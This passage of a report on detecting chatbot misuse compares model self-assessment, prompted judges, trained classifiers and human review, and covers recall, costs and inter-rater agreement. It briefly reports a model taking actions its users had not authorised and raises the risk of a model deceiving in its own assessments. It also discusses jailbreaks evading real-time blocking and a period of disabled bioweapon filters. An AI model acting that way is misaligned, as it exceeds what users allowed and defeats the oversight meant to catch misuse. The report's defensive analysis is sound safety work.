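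If false flags fell at random on the imagined service, about 8,400 innocent accounts a day would collect two or more, but only about 20 would collect four or more. In practice, more innocent accounts would reach four, because false flags cluster on some users. Nearly all of the ten harmful accounts would reach four flags if the detector caught 78% of their harmful exchanges. For legitimate security testers, Anthropic can add to the instruction an exemption naming the system they are allowed to attack. Claude then doesn't flag work on that system but still flags attacks on other systems.

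#### Training and generalisation

Anthropic trained Claude for this task in two stages, according to the same 凤凰网 article, which is the source for the rest of the training details here. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the full safety rules to conversations and wrote model assessments, which Claude learned to reproduce. The training penalty covered only the assessment. Claude therefore learned to judge harmful conversations without also learning to imitate them. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, Claude wrote its own assessments and received a score based on six criteria:

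- whether the output had a valid format
- whether it flagged harm correctly
- whether the category was right
- whether the subcategory was right
- whether it correctly reported a refusal
- how close its priority score was to the teacher's

Recall at a 1% false positive rate rose with model size, from about 16% for the smallest of four sizes to 96% for the largest. It is unclear how the 96% relates to the 78% for Fable 5, because the two figures may come from different models or test sets. Zhang and colleagues say the assessments improve as the models do because the model that held the conversation also assesses it.

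Anthropic researchers also tried removing all the training examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud. Recall on the missing harm barely fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% to 90% or more. Claude probably drew on a general understanding of harm from its earlier training. The result is encouraging for detecting new kinds of crime, but it is weaker evidence that Claude can apply arbitrary rules. Claude could not infer from a general understanding of harm that a games company forbids cheating online but allows it offline.

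#### What the results measure

The figures of 78% and 94% measure agreement with another model, not with people. Suppose 100 conversations are really harmful and the stronger classifier flags 90 of them. If self-assessment catches 78% of those 90, or about 70, its true recall is between 70% and 80%, depending on how many of the other ten it catches. Any of those ten it catches will count as false positives, because the stronger classifier labeled them harmless.

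The true figure may well be near the bottom of that range. Self-assessment was learned from a model, so it is likely to miss the same harms as that model. If the reference classifier misses similar harms, comparing the two will not reveal them. To find them, people would have to independently label a sample of conversations, including some that neither model had flagged.

Self-assessment was much less effective when Anthropic tried using it to block attacks in real time, reducing attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 attributes this to attackers learning at once that an attempt was blocked, which lets them keep rewording it until it works. Anthropic therefore uses the method for after-the-fact monitoring, where attackers do not see the flags.

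#### Can a manipulated model judge itself?

The low score as a block is also relevant to a more basic objection. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a separate moderation model is isolated from whatever led the main model to cooperate. In self-assessment, the model that accepted a jailbreak has to recognise it a moment later using the same weights, with the attacker's text still in its context.

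Anthropic's design addresses part of this objection. Hidden flags make it harder to refine an attack by trial and error, and Zhang and colleagues present self-assessment as an addition to other safeguards. But hiding the flags does not help if a jailbreak misleads Claude in both its reply and its assessment on the first attempt. The 78% does not show how well self-assessment works in such cases, because it is an average over all the conversations that the stronger classifier flagged, which may include many that Claude refused. A more direct test would measure recall only on conversations in which a jailbreak succeeded.

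There is some evidence that a model can recognise a request as harmful and still comply with it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the questions it had correctly identified as harmful. The model failed only to act on its judgement in those cases, and a detector needs only the judgement. However, a jailbreak might change the judgement too, so this evidence weakens O’Shei's objection but does not remove it. O’Shei expects companies to keep both self-assessment and controls that the model cannot override.

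The objection is stronger when a model is judging its own misconduct. According to 凤凰网, self-assessment has recorded cases in which Claude took actions its users had not authorised. A model that had learned to deceive people in its replies could also deceive them in its assessments.

### Where the rule is stored

Like prompting, self-assessment uses a written instruction to produce a written verdict, but the instruction does not contain the policy. Claude learned the policy from the teacher's examples, so it is stored in the model's weights, as in a fine-tuned classifier. This is part of why the method needs so little computing. If the instruction included a long policy, the model would have to process it after every conversation, because the cached results cover only the text before the instruction.

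Prompted judges differ from fine-tuned classifiers in that they read the rule at run time instead of storing it in their weights. A developer can tell which kind a detector is by changing the rule in the prompt and checking whether the verdicts change with it. The name is not a reliable guide, because Anthropic calls both kinds "classifiers". Prompted judges can also be fine-tuned, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-safeguard so that it would follow policies that were not in its training data.

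| Detector | Where the rule is | How to change the rule |
|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard | Weights | New examples and retraining |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Prompt | Edit the policy |
| YuFeng-XGuard, built-in categories | Weights | Retrain, or override in the prompt |
| YuFeng-XGuard, added categories | Prompt | Edit the description |
| Self-assessment, general policy | Weights | New teacher assessments and retraining |
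| Self-assessment, exemptions | Prompt | Edit the instruction |

One model can therefore use both written instructions and what it learned in training. Anthropic can exempt a new security-testing project by editing a line of the instructions, but lastingly changing what Claude treats as fraud would probably require new assessments from the teacher and another round of training.

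## Human labelling

A human reviewer also works from a written policy, but can ask what it means. If a case falls between two rules, the reviewer can raise it with a colleague, and the developer can add the answer to the guidelines.

### From guidelines to a label

Guidelines turn the policy into instructions on what to read, what to score and how to treat common borderline cases. For *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), reviewers labelled replies to jailbreak attempts. They read the request and the reply together but scored only the reply, on a ten-point scale with written descriptions. Refusals and irrelevant replies got a 1 or 2. Reviewers had to ignore how polished the reply was and consider whether it would materially help someone do harm.

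Scoring requests instead of replies can give a very different result. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) covers 6,000 prompts and the replies of seven models. About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 509 of the 6,000 (8.5%) drew a harmful reply from at least one model. Guidelines therefore have to specify whether reviewers are judging the request or the reply. If a model refuses a request for malware, the user gets no help, but the request may still matter to someone deciding whether to close the account.

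New reviewers usually practise on cases with agreed answers before they label real ones. Researchers who hire people online often screen them instead. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, used only people whose first or main language matched the text and whose earlier work had high approval rates.

In double labelling, two people label the same item without seeing each other's answers. If they disagree, a senior reviewer decides or a larger group votes. Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in the Google study *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, describe a variant in which a language model replaces one of the two people. If the model's label differs from the person's and the model's confidence is high, more people label the item and the majority of them decides, without counting the model's label.

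Voting helps most when reviewers make different mistakes. Ten people labelled each item in the *BabelSafe* check, and on deliberately difficult replies 72.6% of their individual labels matched the dataset's. If each reviewer independently had that chance of matching on every reply, a majority of five would match 87% of the time. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because many reviewers tend to make the same mistake on a subtle reply.

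Finally, an auditor relabels a sample of the finished work. Thomas and colleagues sampled 500 of their 50,000 comments for this check. A service can also plant items with known answers in the queue to measure how much harm each reviewer misses and how often they raise false alarms.

### Enforcement and reference labels

Reviewers who enforce the policy mostly see exchanges that a detector has flagged, and they may need the rest of the conversation and the account's history to decide what to do. Somebody has to decide even if the case is ambiguous.

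Reviewers who produce reference labels for training or testing should work without seeing any detector's output. Disagreement between reviewers identifies borderline items, which a developer can set aside or score separately. Enforcement decisions alone make poor reference labels because they cover only what the current detector caught, so a classifier trained on them gets no examples of the harm that detector missed.

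Appeals reveal some enforcement mistakes. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against account bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of the number of appeals. In the following six months the proportion was nearly 11%. The company may have made more mistakes or become more willing to reverse them. Appeals can reveal only wrongful bans, since nobody appeals when a reviewer wrongly clears an account.

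### General reviewers and domain experts

A general reviewer can recognise a threat or a romance scam, but it takes a specialist to judge whether a laboratory protocol would work or whether code exploits a real weakness. A non-specialist may clear a dangerous reply because it looks routine, or flag a textbook passage because it names a pathogen.

Experts are scarce, so it makes sense to use them where one judgement affects many labels, such as when reviewing the constitution behind a classifier's training data. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company asked internal and external experts to comment on a revised constitution for its biology classifier. The retrained classifier flags far fewer harmless biology requests. In *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that Anthropic was also hiring specialist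 analysts for nuclear, chemical and biological harm.

The difference between general reviewers and experts also complicates any claim that a model labels as well as people do. Thomas and colleagues mention an earlier test in which GPT-4 came close to reviewers with limited training but fell short of experts. GPT-4 is long out of date, but anyone comparing newer models with people would still need to specify which people the models matched.

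### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is misleading when harm is rare, because two reviewers who flag almost nothing will agree on almost everything. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the reviewers would agree if each assigned labels at random but kept their own overall share of harmful ones.

Suppose reviewers A and B label the same 100 items. Each marks 10% as harmful, and they agree on 90%:

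| | B: harmful | B: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **A: harmful** | 5 | 5 |
| **A: harmless** | 5 | 85 |

By chance, both reviewers would choose "harmful" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of items and "harmless" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. This is much lower than the 90% raw agreement because, as the table shows, each reviewer agrees with only half of the other's "harmful" labels.

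If A and B had each marked half the items as harmful and still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Kappas from collections with different shares of harmful items are therefore hard to compare.

### How far people agree

People agree fairly well on clear cases and much less on borderline ones. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), reviewers labelled prompts sampled from those that a strong automated detector had misclassified. On the 225 prompts labelled by at least two people, agreement (kappa) was 0.55 after the researchers reduced a four-point scale to harmful or harmless. Reviewers who disagreed were usually one step apart on the original scale. Replacing the dataset's original labels with the reviewers' combined ones still slightly improved a classifier trained on the same prompts, raising its average F1 score from 0.800 to 0.811.

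Even on less selective material, some reviewers can apply the same rule more strictly than others. In an audit for *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, two people and a language-model judge labelled 1,050 pairs of prompts and replies. All three agreed on 90.29% of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among three or more labellers, was 0.72. Randolph's kappa is the paper's preferred measure for data in which harm is rare. It sets chance agreement at 50% for two labels, however rare harm is, and comes to about 0.87 on these counts. The choice of kappa can therefore change how reliable the same labels appear.

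The two people marked 161 and 103 pairs as harmful, so they must have disagreed on at least 58. The judge marked 163 and was closer to the first person than the two people were to each other. If only the second person's labels were the reference, at least 60 of the judge's flags would count as false positives, and its precision could not exceed 63%. Its measured performance could be nearly perfect if the first person's labels were used instead.

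### People and models on the same items

Several 2026 benchmarks compare human labels with a model's:

- *IndicSafeEval* (2026) had two native speakers label each item in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, using the same policy and scoring guidelines as the judge.
- *IndicSafe* (2026), a separate benchmark for South Asia, had people check 5% of GPT-4o's labels.
- *AICompanionBench* (2026) compared six open models with one trained reviewer, who sorted conversations with AI companions into nine categories.
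- *MHSafeEval* (2026) had two domain experts judge about 90 chatbot replies on mental health.

| Benchmark | Kappa between people and models |
|---|---|
| *IndicSafeEval*, safe or unsafe | 0.81 to 0.84, depending on language |
| *IndicSafe*, harmful instructions | 0.71 |
| *IndicSafe*, ambiguous prompts | 0.56 |
| *AICompanionBench*, before revision | 0.59 |
| *MHSafeEval* | 0.33 to 0.39 |

Shared guidelines may partly explain the high agreement in *IndicSafeEval*. In *IndicSafe*, agreement fell as the material became more ambiguous, much as it does between people. These kappas are in roughly the same range as those between human reviewers, so a model's disagreement with one person is weak evidence that the model is wrong.

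The *MHSafeEval* result is less reassuring. The model agreed with expert A on 86.8% of replies and with expert B on 80.0%, yet kappa was lower for A (0.33) than for B (0.39). The published percentages imply that A called 82 of 91 replies harmful, so a model could agree with A most of the time by flagging nearly everything. The model flagged five of the nine replies that A considered harmless and 14 of the 23 that B considered harmless, a problem that the raw agreement does not reveal. These counts are small, but a detector with a similar false positive rate would be useless on ordinary traffic.

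### Speed, pay and capacity

Thomas and colleagues estimate that a human decision takes seconds to minutes, excluding time in the queue. They cite a price of $0.08 per item from a commercial labelling service. At the $12 an hour that *BabelSafe* paid its reviewers, $0.08 covers 24 seconds of work. That may be enough for a short comment, but reading a long conversation and checking it against a policy takes longer. At three minutes, each label would cost $0.60 in wages.

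The imagined service's detector, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, produces about 10,090 flags a day. Reading each for three minutes would take about 505 hours, or 63 eight-hour shifts. The false positive rate largely determines the size of the team:

| False positive rate | Flags a day | Hours of review | Eight-hour shifts | Wages at $12 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,090 | 5,005 | 626 | $60,000 |
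| 0.1% | about 10,090 | 505 | 63 | $6,100 |
| 0.01% | about 1,090 | 55 | 7 | $650 |

In the middle row, the service pays about $67 in wages for each harmful exchange that reaches a reviewer. Staffing 63 shifts every day of the week takes about 88 people working five days each, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave. Without a detector, reading all 10 million exchanges would take 62,500 shifts a day.

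Those figures allow for one reading of each flag, which may not be enough. If reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless flags, they will confirm about 500 harmless exchanges a day and at most 90 harmful ones. Having a second person check every confirmed case would add about 590 readings, or 30 hours, and would leave about 25 of the 500 mistakes if the two reviewers' errors were independent. Labelling everything twice would double the workload, but it would also catch harmful exchanges that one reviewer had wrongly cleared.

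Developers can reduce the workload with more automated filtering, but this lowers recall somewhat. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi (2026), Anthropic does this when it monitors its staff's use of AI agents. Models check the agents' work, further automated stages filter and summarise the results, and researchers read about 50 records a week. In tests, the later filtering cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true positives. A similar cut on the imagined service would leave about 54 false flags a day, which one person could read in under three hours. If the filter also removed half of the true positives, recall would fall from 90% to 45%.

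### Exposure to harmful material

Reviewers may spend their working day reading about abuse, violence and suicide. Thomas and colleagues cite earlier research on the burden of this exposure, but they treat reviewers' wellbeing as outside the scope of their study, apart from noting that models can reduce the number of reviews. Reviewers for *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* took part voluntarily and learned beforehand how the researchers would use their labels. The material included hateful and otherwise disturbing replies, which a benchmark for harmful output needs. Neither study measured distress, so they don't show how often labelling harms people or which protections work.

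Reducing the number of reviews can increase each reviewer's exposure to harmful material if the team shrinks too. With 63 people sharing 10,090 flags a day, each would read about 160 and find one or two harmful exchanges. If better filtering cut the false flags to 1,000, seven people could do the work, but each would read about 13 harmful exchanges a day because the same amount of harmful material would be split among fewer people. A developer that improves its filters may therefore need to rotate reviewers more often.

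### Showing reviewers a model's verdict

Google's 2024 study is an early example of reviewers and language models sharing the work. Thomas and colleagues tested PaLM 2, then a current Google model, on 50,000 English comments that people had already labelled. With the best prompt, its accuracy ranged from 90.1% for harassment to 98.7% for election misinformation. In a trial on a real review queue, one prompt covering more than 20 policies caught 95.1% of the violations. Google could then automate decisions on 41.5% of the queue, leaving people more time for borderline cases. However, about one violation in twenty could leave the queue without a person seeing it.

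In another experiment, the model highlighted passages that might break a policy, and reviewers' precision and recall both rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. Thomas and colleagues warn that such help may bias people towards agreeing with the model. Reviewers still make the decision, but they may skim passages that the model failed to mark.

*AICompanionBench* shows how models can influence reference labels. The reviewer first labelled 2,123 conversations independently, then revised the labels using the predictions of six models as a reference. The revision probably corrected some slips, but it may also have replaced some sound human judgements with the models' mistakes, in which case a similar model tested against the final labels would score too well. The reviewer also saw only conversations that at least four of the six models had labelled unsafe, so harm that most of the models missed could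 not enter the benchmark.

A reviewer's deference to a model is hard to detect afterwards because it looks like improved agreement. If a person and a model disagree on 100 of 1,000 items and the person adopts the model's label on half of those 100, agreement rises from 90% to 95%, whether or not the model was right. The experts for *MHSafeEval* avoided this by working without knowing the model's predictions. If reviewers need a model's help, a developer can have them record a label before they see the model's prediction, and keep both labels.

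### Access for labellers

People who produce training data often need to use a model as well as read its replies, and red-teamers have to ask it for harmful material. This access can allow misuse, as an incident at Anthropic illustrates. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes the incident, drawing on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026).

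From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors vetted them, but many of these vendors could not have screened out even the lower tier of attackers that Anthropic plans for. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

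The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It switched off both blocking and the classifiers' logging, so no flags reached reviewers. Anthropic still had the conversations, and it later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent in the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. According to Constantin, staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-team transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

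This makes large-scale misuse less likely, but that conclusion depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognised harm from the users' messages. The red-team transcripts are the weaker part of the evidence, because a malicious red-teamer's questions would look like everyone else's, and because finding no misuse in a sample of 30 is compatible with a misuse rate of up to about one in ten.

Many labelling jobs do not need this much access. Someone who rates stored replies can work without a live model, and a developer can reserve unblocked access for a smaller group that it has screened itself. Developers can also keep records when they turn blocking off. A blog post on the incident, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), recommends separating blocking from record-keeping and regularly sending known violations through the system to check that it still raises an alarm. A single test message could have exposed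 the fault on the platform, where the classifiers had raised no alarms for eleven months.

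## Expressiveness: which rules each detector can follow

Expressiveness is the range of rules that a developer can make a detector apply. It depends on three questions:

- Can the developer state the rule to the detector?
- Does the detector then apply the rule correctly?
- How quickly can the developer change the rule?

Expressiveness is different from accuracy on one fixed rule. A classifier may catch nearly every request for help with chemical weapons and still be useless against a new betting scam until its developer retrains it. A detector also has to apply the rules it accepts as text, and a prompted judge falls short if it is given a policy with twenty exceptions and fails to apply half of them.

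Real moderation policies can be long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,000 in Meta's. Human reviewers and prompted judges can work directly from the policy text. A fine-tuned classifier learns the policy from labelled examples, which can convey distinctions that experts recognise but struggle to put into words.

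### Accuracy with a fixed idea of harm

The benchmark BELLS is often relevant to the choice between trained and prompted detectors, but it tests accuracy more than expressiveness. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn presented it in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*. They collected 990 direct prompts, a third of them harmless, a third borderline and a third harmful, and made more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. They then compared five specialised products with six general-purpose models, which they simply told to answer 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one. The overall score leaves out the borderline prompts:

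score = ¼ × recall on jailbreaks + ¼ × recall on direct prompts + ½ × (1 − false positive rate)

A detector that flags everything or nothing scores 0.5. GPT-4 scored 0.926, and the best product, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820. About four-fifths of that gap comes from false positives, because NeMo flagged 18.9% of the harmless prompts and GPT-4 flagged 1.5%. Even GPT-4's rate would produce 150,000 false flags a day on the imagined service.

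Some of the products did badly because they are designed for a different task. LLM Guard detects the form of a jailbreak, so it misses a plain question about making a bomb. It flagged none of the direct harmful prompts in nine of the eleven categories of harm, but it caught about 80% of the jailbreaks. (The paper's summary table appears to have these two columns swapped.)

NeMo is a prompted judge too. It ran GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt, so the main comparison is between two prompted models, and the stronger model did better. BELLS also ran its experiments in early 2025, with models that are now long out of date. It tested only single requests without replies, and GPT-4 helped label the prompts it was later tested on. BELLS therefore doesn't show whether trained detectors are better or worse than prompted ones.

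It is also weak evidence about rule-following, because the question given to the models contained no rule. GPT-4 flagged 30% of the prompts in the "expert advice" category and the other general models flagged between 3% and 30%, while Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, flagged 47%. A request for expert advice doesn't look harmful unless a policy forbids it, so the general models might have done much better with that policy in the prompt.

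*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) repeated the comparison with 33 newer systems. Trained detectors have caught up on clear-cut harm: the best of them and the best general models both caught 93–96% of ordinary harmful content, with no significant difference. General models still had higher median recall on three of the four jailbreak datasets, while two dedicated detectors led on prompt injection. However, the moderation tests deliberately excluded borderline content, where the exact wording of a rule makes the most difference.

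### Following a written policy

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested rule-following more directly by pairing each of 1,000 conversations with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first policy has about 16 rules that a detector can check separately. The second adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The third has about 33 rules, all written in terms of invented concepts so that a model cannot fall back on familiar ideas of harm. To get a case right, the detector has to list exactly the rules that the conversation breaks.

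| Detector | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These figures understate accuracy on individual rules, because one wrong rule among 16 makes the whole answer wrong. If mistakes were independent, GPT-5.5 would score 54% by getting about 96% of individual rules right. The same calculation gives 96% for the second policy and 94% for the third, so much of the first drop could come from the longer list of rules. Some of the apparent mistakes may also be errors in the labels, which other models wrote and experts only partly checked.

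OpenAI's judge for custom policies, gpt-oss-safeguard, scored 2% on the second policy, but 42% when the researchers asked it about one rule at a time and gathered the relevant parts of the policy for it. The model could apply most of the rules but couldn't keep track of how they fitted together. A developer with a long policy should probably split it into separate checks, though this means running the judge many times.

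More reasoning also helped where the rules interact. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning from its lowest to its highest setting added 5.5 points on the second policy and 14.5 on the third, on a score that gives credit for near misses. It added little on separate rules. That difference may explain why extra reasoning did not help gpt-oss-safeguard in the AdaGuard tests, if those policies contained few exceptions.

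#### Instructions or examples

A developer can also show a judge past decisions instead of giving it a policy. Majumdar and colleagues compared the two methods on 4,000 Bluesky posts, many with images, which they had labelled themselves. They used nine of Bluesky's labels for harm, such as threats, self-harm, intolerance and several kinds of sexual content, and a tenth for anything else unsafe. The policy prompt contained the definitions of the labels, the reasons behind them and detailed rules. The prompt with past decisions contained ten posts that Bluesky had moderated under each of those nine labels, plus ten safe posts. Neither method involved any training.

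The fairest test used 1,000 posts drawn at random, of which people judged 2.7% unsafe. The table gives F1 scores.

| Detector | Written policy | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Bluesky's own moderation scored 0.22 because it caught only about one in eight of the harmful posts, although it flagged no harmless ones. The difference between 0.60 and 0.59 is too small to be meaningful in a sample with about 27 harmful posts. The study does show that detailed rules matter. With only the names and definitions of the labels, the models flagged far too many posts, and adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags. Typical examples of each label worked best. Using the moderated posts most similar to the one under review as examples made the models flag too much, probably because a harmless post then appeared alongside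 similar harmful ones.

Majumdar and colleagues also gave Bluesky's policy to two detectors that other companies had trained for AI safety. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.14 with its built-in categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. Llama 4, the general model Meta built it from, scored 0.44. Training on a fixed list of harms seems to have made the model worse at following any other list. Shieldstral's developers trained it to accept different policies, but it flagged 34% of the random posts and scored 0.13, against 0.35 for the general model it came from.

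Training doesn't always have this effect. Kazemi Rad and colleagues trained AdaGuard on policies that change from case to case. With 4 billion parameters, it scored 88.2% on policies supplied at run time, while Gemma 4, a general model with 26 billion parameters, scored 88.8%. But AdaGuard's test resembled its training more than Bluesky's posts resembled Shieldstral's training, so a developer who buys a detector "for any policy" still has to test it on their own policy.

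Social-media posts are only a partial stand-in for misuse of AI. A rude or graphic post is harmful in itself, whereas a reply about malware is harmful because of what the user can do with it. None of Bluesky's nine labels covers weapons or hacking, and the researchers judged each post without the surrounding thread. The benefit of detailed rules probably carries over to AI conversations, since over-flagging is a problem there too, but the scores probably don't.

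### Four hard cases

The benchmarks mostly contain cases that a detector can decide using only the text it is given. The following four cases are harder, each for a different reason.

#### A drug dose for a claimed nurse

A user who claims to be a nurse asks for the highest safe dose of a sedative. The policy allows the answer for clinicians and forbids it for anyone who may intend self-harm. A developer can state this rule to a judge or a reviewer in one sentence, but the conversation doesn't show whether the user is a nurse or intends self-harm. Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that accepts free-text rules at run time (*Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*). They excluded rules of this kind because nobody could check them from the transcript.

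One solution is to supply the missing fact. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests AI agents on permissions that depend on a company's records, whereas an earlier benchmark treated the stated context as true. A hospital could give the judge a verified job title along with the conversation. Without a verified title, the policy has to define how to treat an unproven claim. The medical detector in the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) labels a reply unsafe whenever missing information leaves a serious safety concern unresolved. That rule is easy to apply, but it also blocks real nurses who cannot prove their job.

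Judges tend to make the opposite mistake. Zhang, He and colleagues found that models often applied an exception because of a single phrase and overlooked other parts of the conversation that ruled it out. If a user says "I'm a nurse" after ten messages describing despair, for example, the judge needs an instruction to weigh those messages against the claim.

A classifier may judge a request by its topic alone, without taking the claim into account. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained linear probes on 100 clearly harmful and 100 ordinary requests, then tested them on 70 pairs in which a harmful and a legitimate request covered the same topic. Depending on the guarded model, the probes flagged 94–100% of the harmful requests and 69–99% of the legitimate ones. They had mostly learned to recognise dangerous topics. Training on matched pairs restored the distinction for all three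 models Schwarz tried it on, which supports HaloGuard's practice of writing a harmless counterpart for every harmful prompt. Such pairs could teach a classifier to separate a question about safe dosing from one about overdosing, but not to tell who is asking.

A human reviewer cannot verify the claim from the text either, but can check the account's history for signs of clinical work or distress and ask someone who knows the customer.

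#### Help beyond a textbook

Suppose a policy forbids only help that goes beyond a standard textbook. The rule is short, but to apply it, a detector must have learned what textbooks contain, because that information isn't in the conversation. It must also judge whether the reply is correct, since a confident but wrong protocol helps an attacker less than the textbook does.

A prompted judge can weigh arguments on both sides before deciding whether a reply breaks a policy. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) does this through a debate between copies of a language model. The system first retrieves the policy passages most relevant to the reply. One copy then generates arguments that the reply breaks the policy and could lead to real harm. A second copy generates counterarguments, for instance that the information is available through legitimate channels or that acting on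 it would be very difficult. After two rounds, a third copy gives the reply one to three points for breaking the policy and one to three for practical danger. A total of five or six means unsafe, four is borderline, and anything less is safe.

Under this scheme, a reply that plainly breaks the wording of a policy but only repeats a textbook could get three points for breaking the policy and one for practical danger, which makes it borderline. To apply the textbook rule exactly, a developer would have to change the scoring so that low practical danger always meant safe. The debate also relies on what the model learned about textbooks in training, unless the developer adds the textbooks to the documents the system can retrieve.

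For a classifier, the developer has to turn the comparison into examples that break the rule and examples that don't. This is hard for borderline cases. Anthropic's first classifiers, for example, wrongly flagged some graduate-level chemistry questions. A specialist has to check the examples, and would also be the best human reviewer for such a rule.

Public benchmarks can't show which detector handles such a rule well. Waibl and colleagues did not check whether the harmful replies in their test set were factually correct, because this was outside their expertise, so a detector could score 95% on those replies without being able to tell a working method from nonsense.

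#### Forty harmless requests, one harmful project

A user might make forty ordinary requests that together form a fraud campaign. The developer can easily state a rule against this ("flag requests that add up to a forbidden project"), but a detector that labels one exchange at a time cannot apply it.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much it helps a judge to see more of the conversation. They split each of 582 harmful projects into three to thirteen requests and had a language model simulate an agent carrying them out. A prompted judge that saw one of the agent's messages at a time caught 78% of the projects. The same model caught 96% when it saw the whole conversation so far. Both rates were measured with false alarms allowed on up to 10% of harmless conversations, which is a high limit. If each of the imagined service's 500,000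 accounts held one conversation a day, it would permit up to 50,000 false alarms a day.

Flagging a harmful project is also easier than flagging it at the right moment. Pramod and colleagues marked the stretch of each conversation between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. The judge that saw everything raised its first alarm within this stretch in only 17% of the projects, and the best method they tried did so in 50%. Nearly all the other alarms came too early, often over preparations that were harmless in themselves. An early alarm may help a team that reviews accounts afterwards, but it is a poor basis for cutting off a reply, because an honest customer's project may look the same at that stage.

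The wording of the question greatly affected what the judge could detect. When the researchers asked about the intent behind all the tasks together, the judge did well on split projects but could not recognise prompt injections. It ranked a hijacked conversation above a harmless one only 52% of the time, which is about chance. When they asked about the agent's latest action instead, this rose to 98.5% without any retraining, and performance on split projects hardly changed.

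An exchange classifier also receives the earlier conversation, so it could learn to spot such projects, but only if its training data included whole projects as well as single harmful requests. Neither kind of detector can connect requests that the user spreads over several conversations unless another system brings them together, as Anthropic's hierarchical summaries do. Human reviewers have the same limit. A reviewer who saw all forty requests together might see the plan at once, but nobody will gather them for review if none of them raises a flag.

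#### A harm first seen yesterday

If criminals start using chatbots for a kind of fraud that the policy doesn't mention, a developer can add a paragraph about it to a prompted judge's policy the next day, which is faster than retraining a classifier.

Suleymanov and colleagues tested this kind of change by replacing CourtGuard's safety policy with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism. Without retraining, the system correctly classified 90 of 100 edits, half of them vandalism. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model also got 90, and the general model that both were running on got 86. A difference of four edits could easily be chance. Wikipedia's rules are also old and public, so they were probably in the models' training data, and the score of 86 without any special method suggests that the models could already recognize vandalism fairly well. The test shows that the policy can be swapped, but it is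 weak evidence that a judge can follow an unfamiliar one.

In a second test, the researchers gave CourtGuard European privacy and copyright law, along with 33 difficult cases to decide. A legal expert agreed with 31 of its 33 conclusions (93.9%). However, the expert was reviewing CourtGuard's reasoning and might have agreed less often if they had decided the cases independently.

The invented policies in *SafePyramid* are a stricter test. Even GPT-5.5 got the full list of broken rules right in only about one case in eight. Most new harms are less strange than these policies. To detect a new kind of fraud, a judge can combine a short description of it with what it has already learned about deception, just as Claude's self-assessments detected financial fraud without training examples of it. The judge is more likely to fail if the new rule conflicts with how it usually classifies harm, for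 example by forbidding something that looks innocent.

Human reviewers can also start on a new rule the same day, provided they receive all of it. Pitis and colleagues had three people check 75 labels based on regulations. The reviewers often marked a rule as not applicable when the conversation had been labelled as breaking it. They had not been told the conditions under which each rule applies. After the researchers added those conditions, a majority or plurality of the reviewers disagreed with only nine of the 75 labels.

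Human reviewers can also report a new kind of harm before anyone has written a rule for it. A reviewer checking a conversation for malware may notice an odd new scam and tell a colleague. A judge or classifier returns only the labels its developer has asked for, so it can report an unlisted harm only if the developer has included a catch-all label, such as Bluesky's "other unsafe", and someone reads the content given that label.

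## Latency and cost

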